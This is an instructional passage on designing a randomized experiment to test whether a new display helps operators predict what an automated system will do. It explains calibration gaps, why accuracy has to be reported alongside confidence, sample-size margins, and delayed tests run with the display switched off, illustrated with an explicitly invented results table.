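1. Recruit people who will really use the system, and randomly give half of them the old display and half the new one. Keep the automation and the training the same.
2. Run a series of simulated situations, including ordinary ones and some from the search for hidden modes. Pause each one just before the system does something revealing.
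3. Ask what the system will do next and how likely the answer is to be right. Let people say that they have never considered the question, and record this separately from their best guess.
4. Score every answer against what the system does, but wait until the end to reveal the results, so that the early situations don't teach people the answers to later ones.

The table gives invented results for two displays, plus a third group that used the old display after a warning about overconfidence. The gap measures each group's overconfidence.

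| Group | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| New display | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Old display with a warning | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The new display and the warning both reduce the gap from 0.25 to 0.05, but only the new display makes people right more often. The warned operators still misjudge 40% of situations. A manufacturer that published only the gap could claim that a sticker reading "You may be overconfident" worked as well as a much better display. Accuracy therefore has to be reported alongside the gap.

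Researchers should report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, as well as overall accuracy and average confidence. Operators with the new display who get 75% of answers right and are 80% sure on average might be 80% sure of every answer. Or they might be 85% sure of their right answers and 65% sure of their wrong ones (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.80). The second group would be safer because they have some idea of when to check.

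The test needs a fair number of operators. With 20 operators in each group and ten situations each, the 15-point improvement in accuracy would have a margin of error of about 9 points. With five operators in each group and four situations each, the margin would be about 29 points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. The true margins would be somewhat wider, because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

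Finally, operators may predict well only because the new display shows them what comes next. That is useful, but it does not mean their mental model has improved. To test this, researchers could bring both groups back after a few months of normal use and ask them about new situations with the display switched off. If the group with the new display did no better than the other, its members had been reading the answers off the screen and would be no better prepared if the screen failed.
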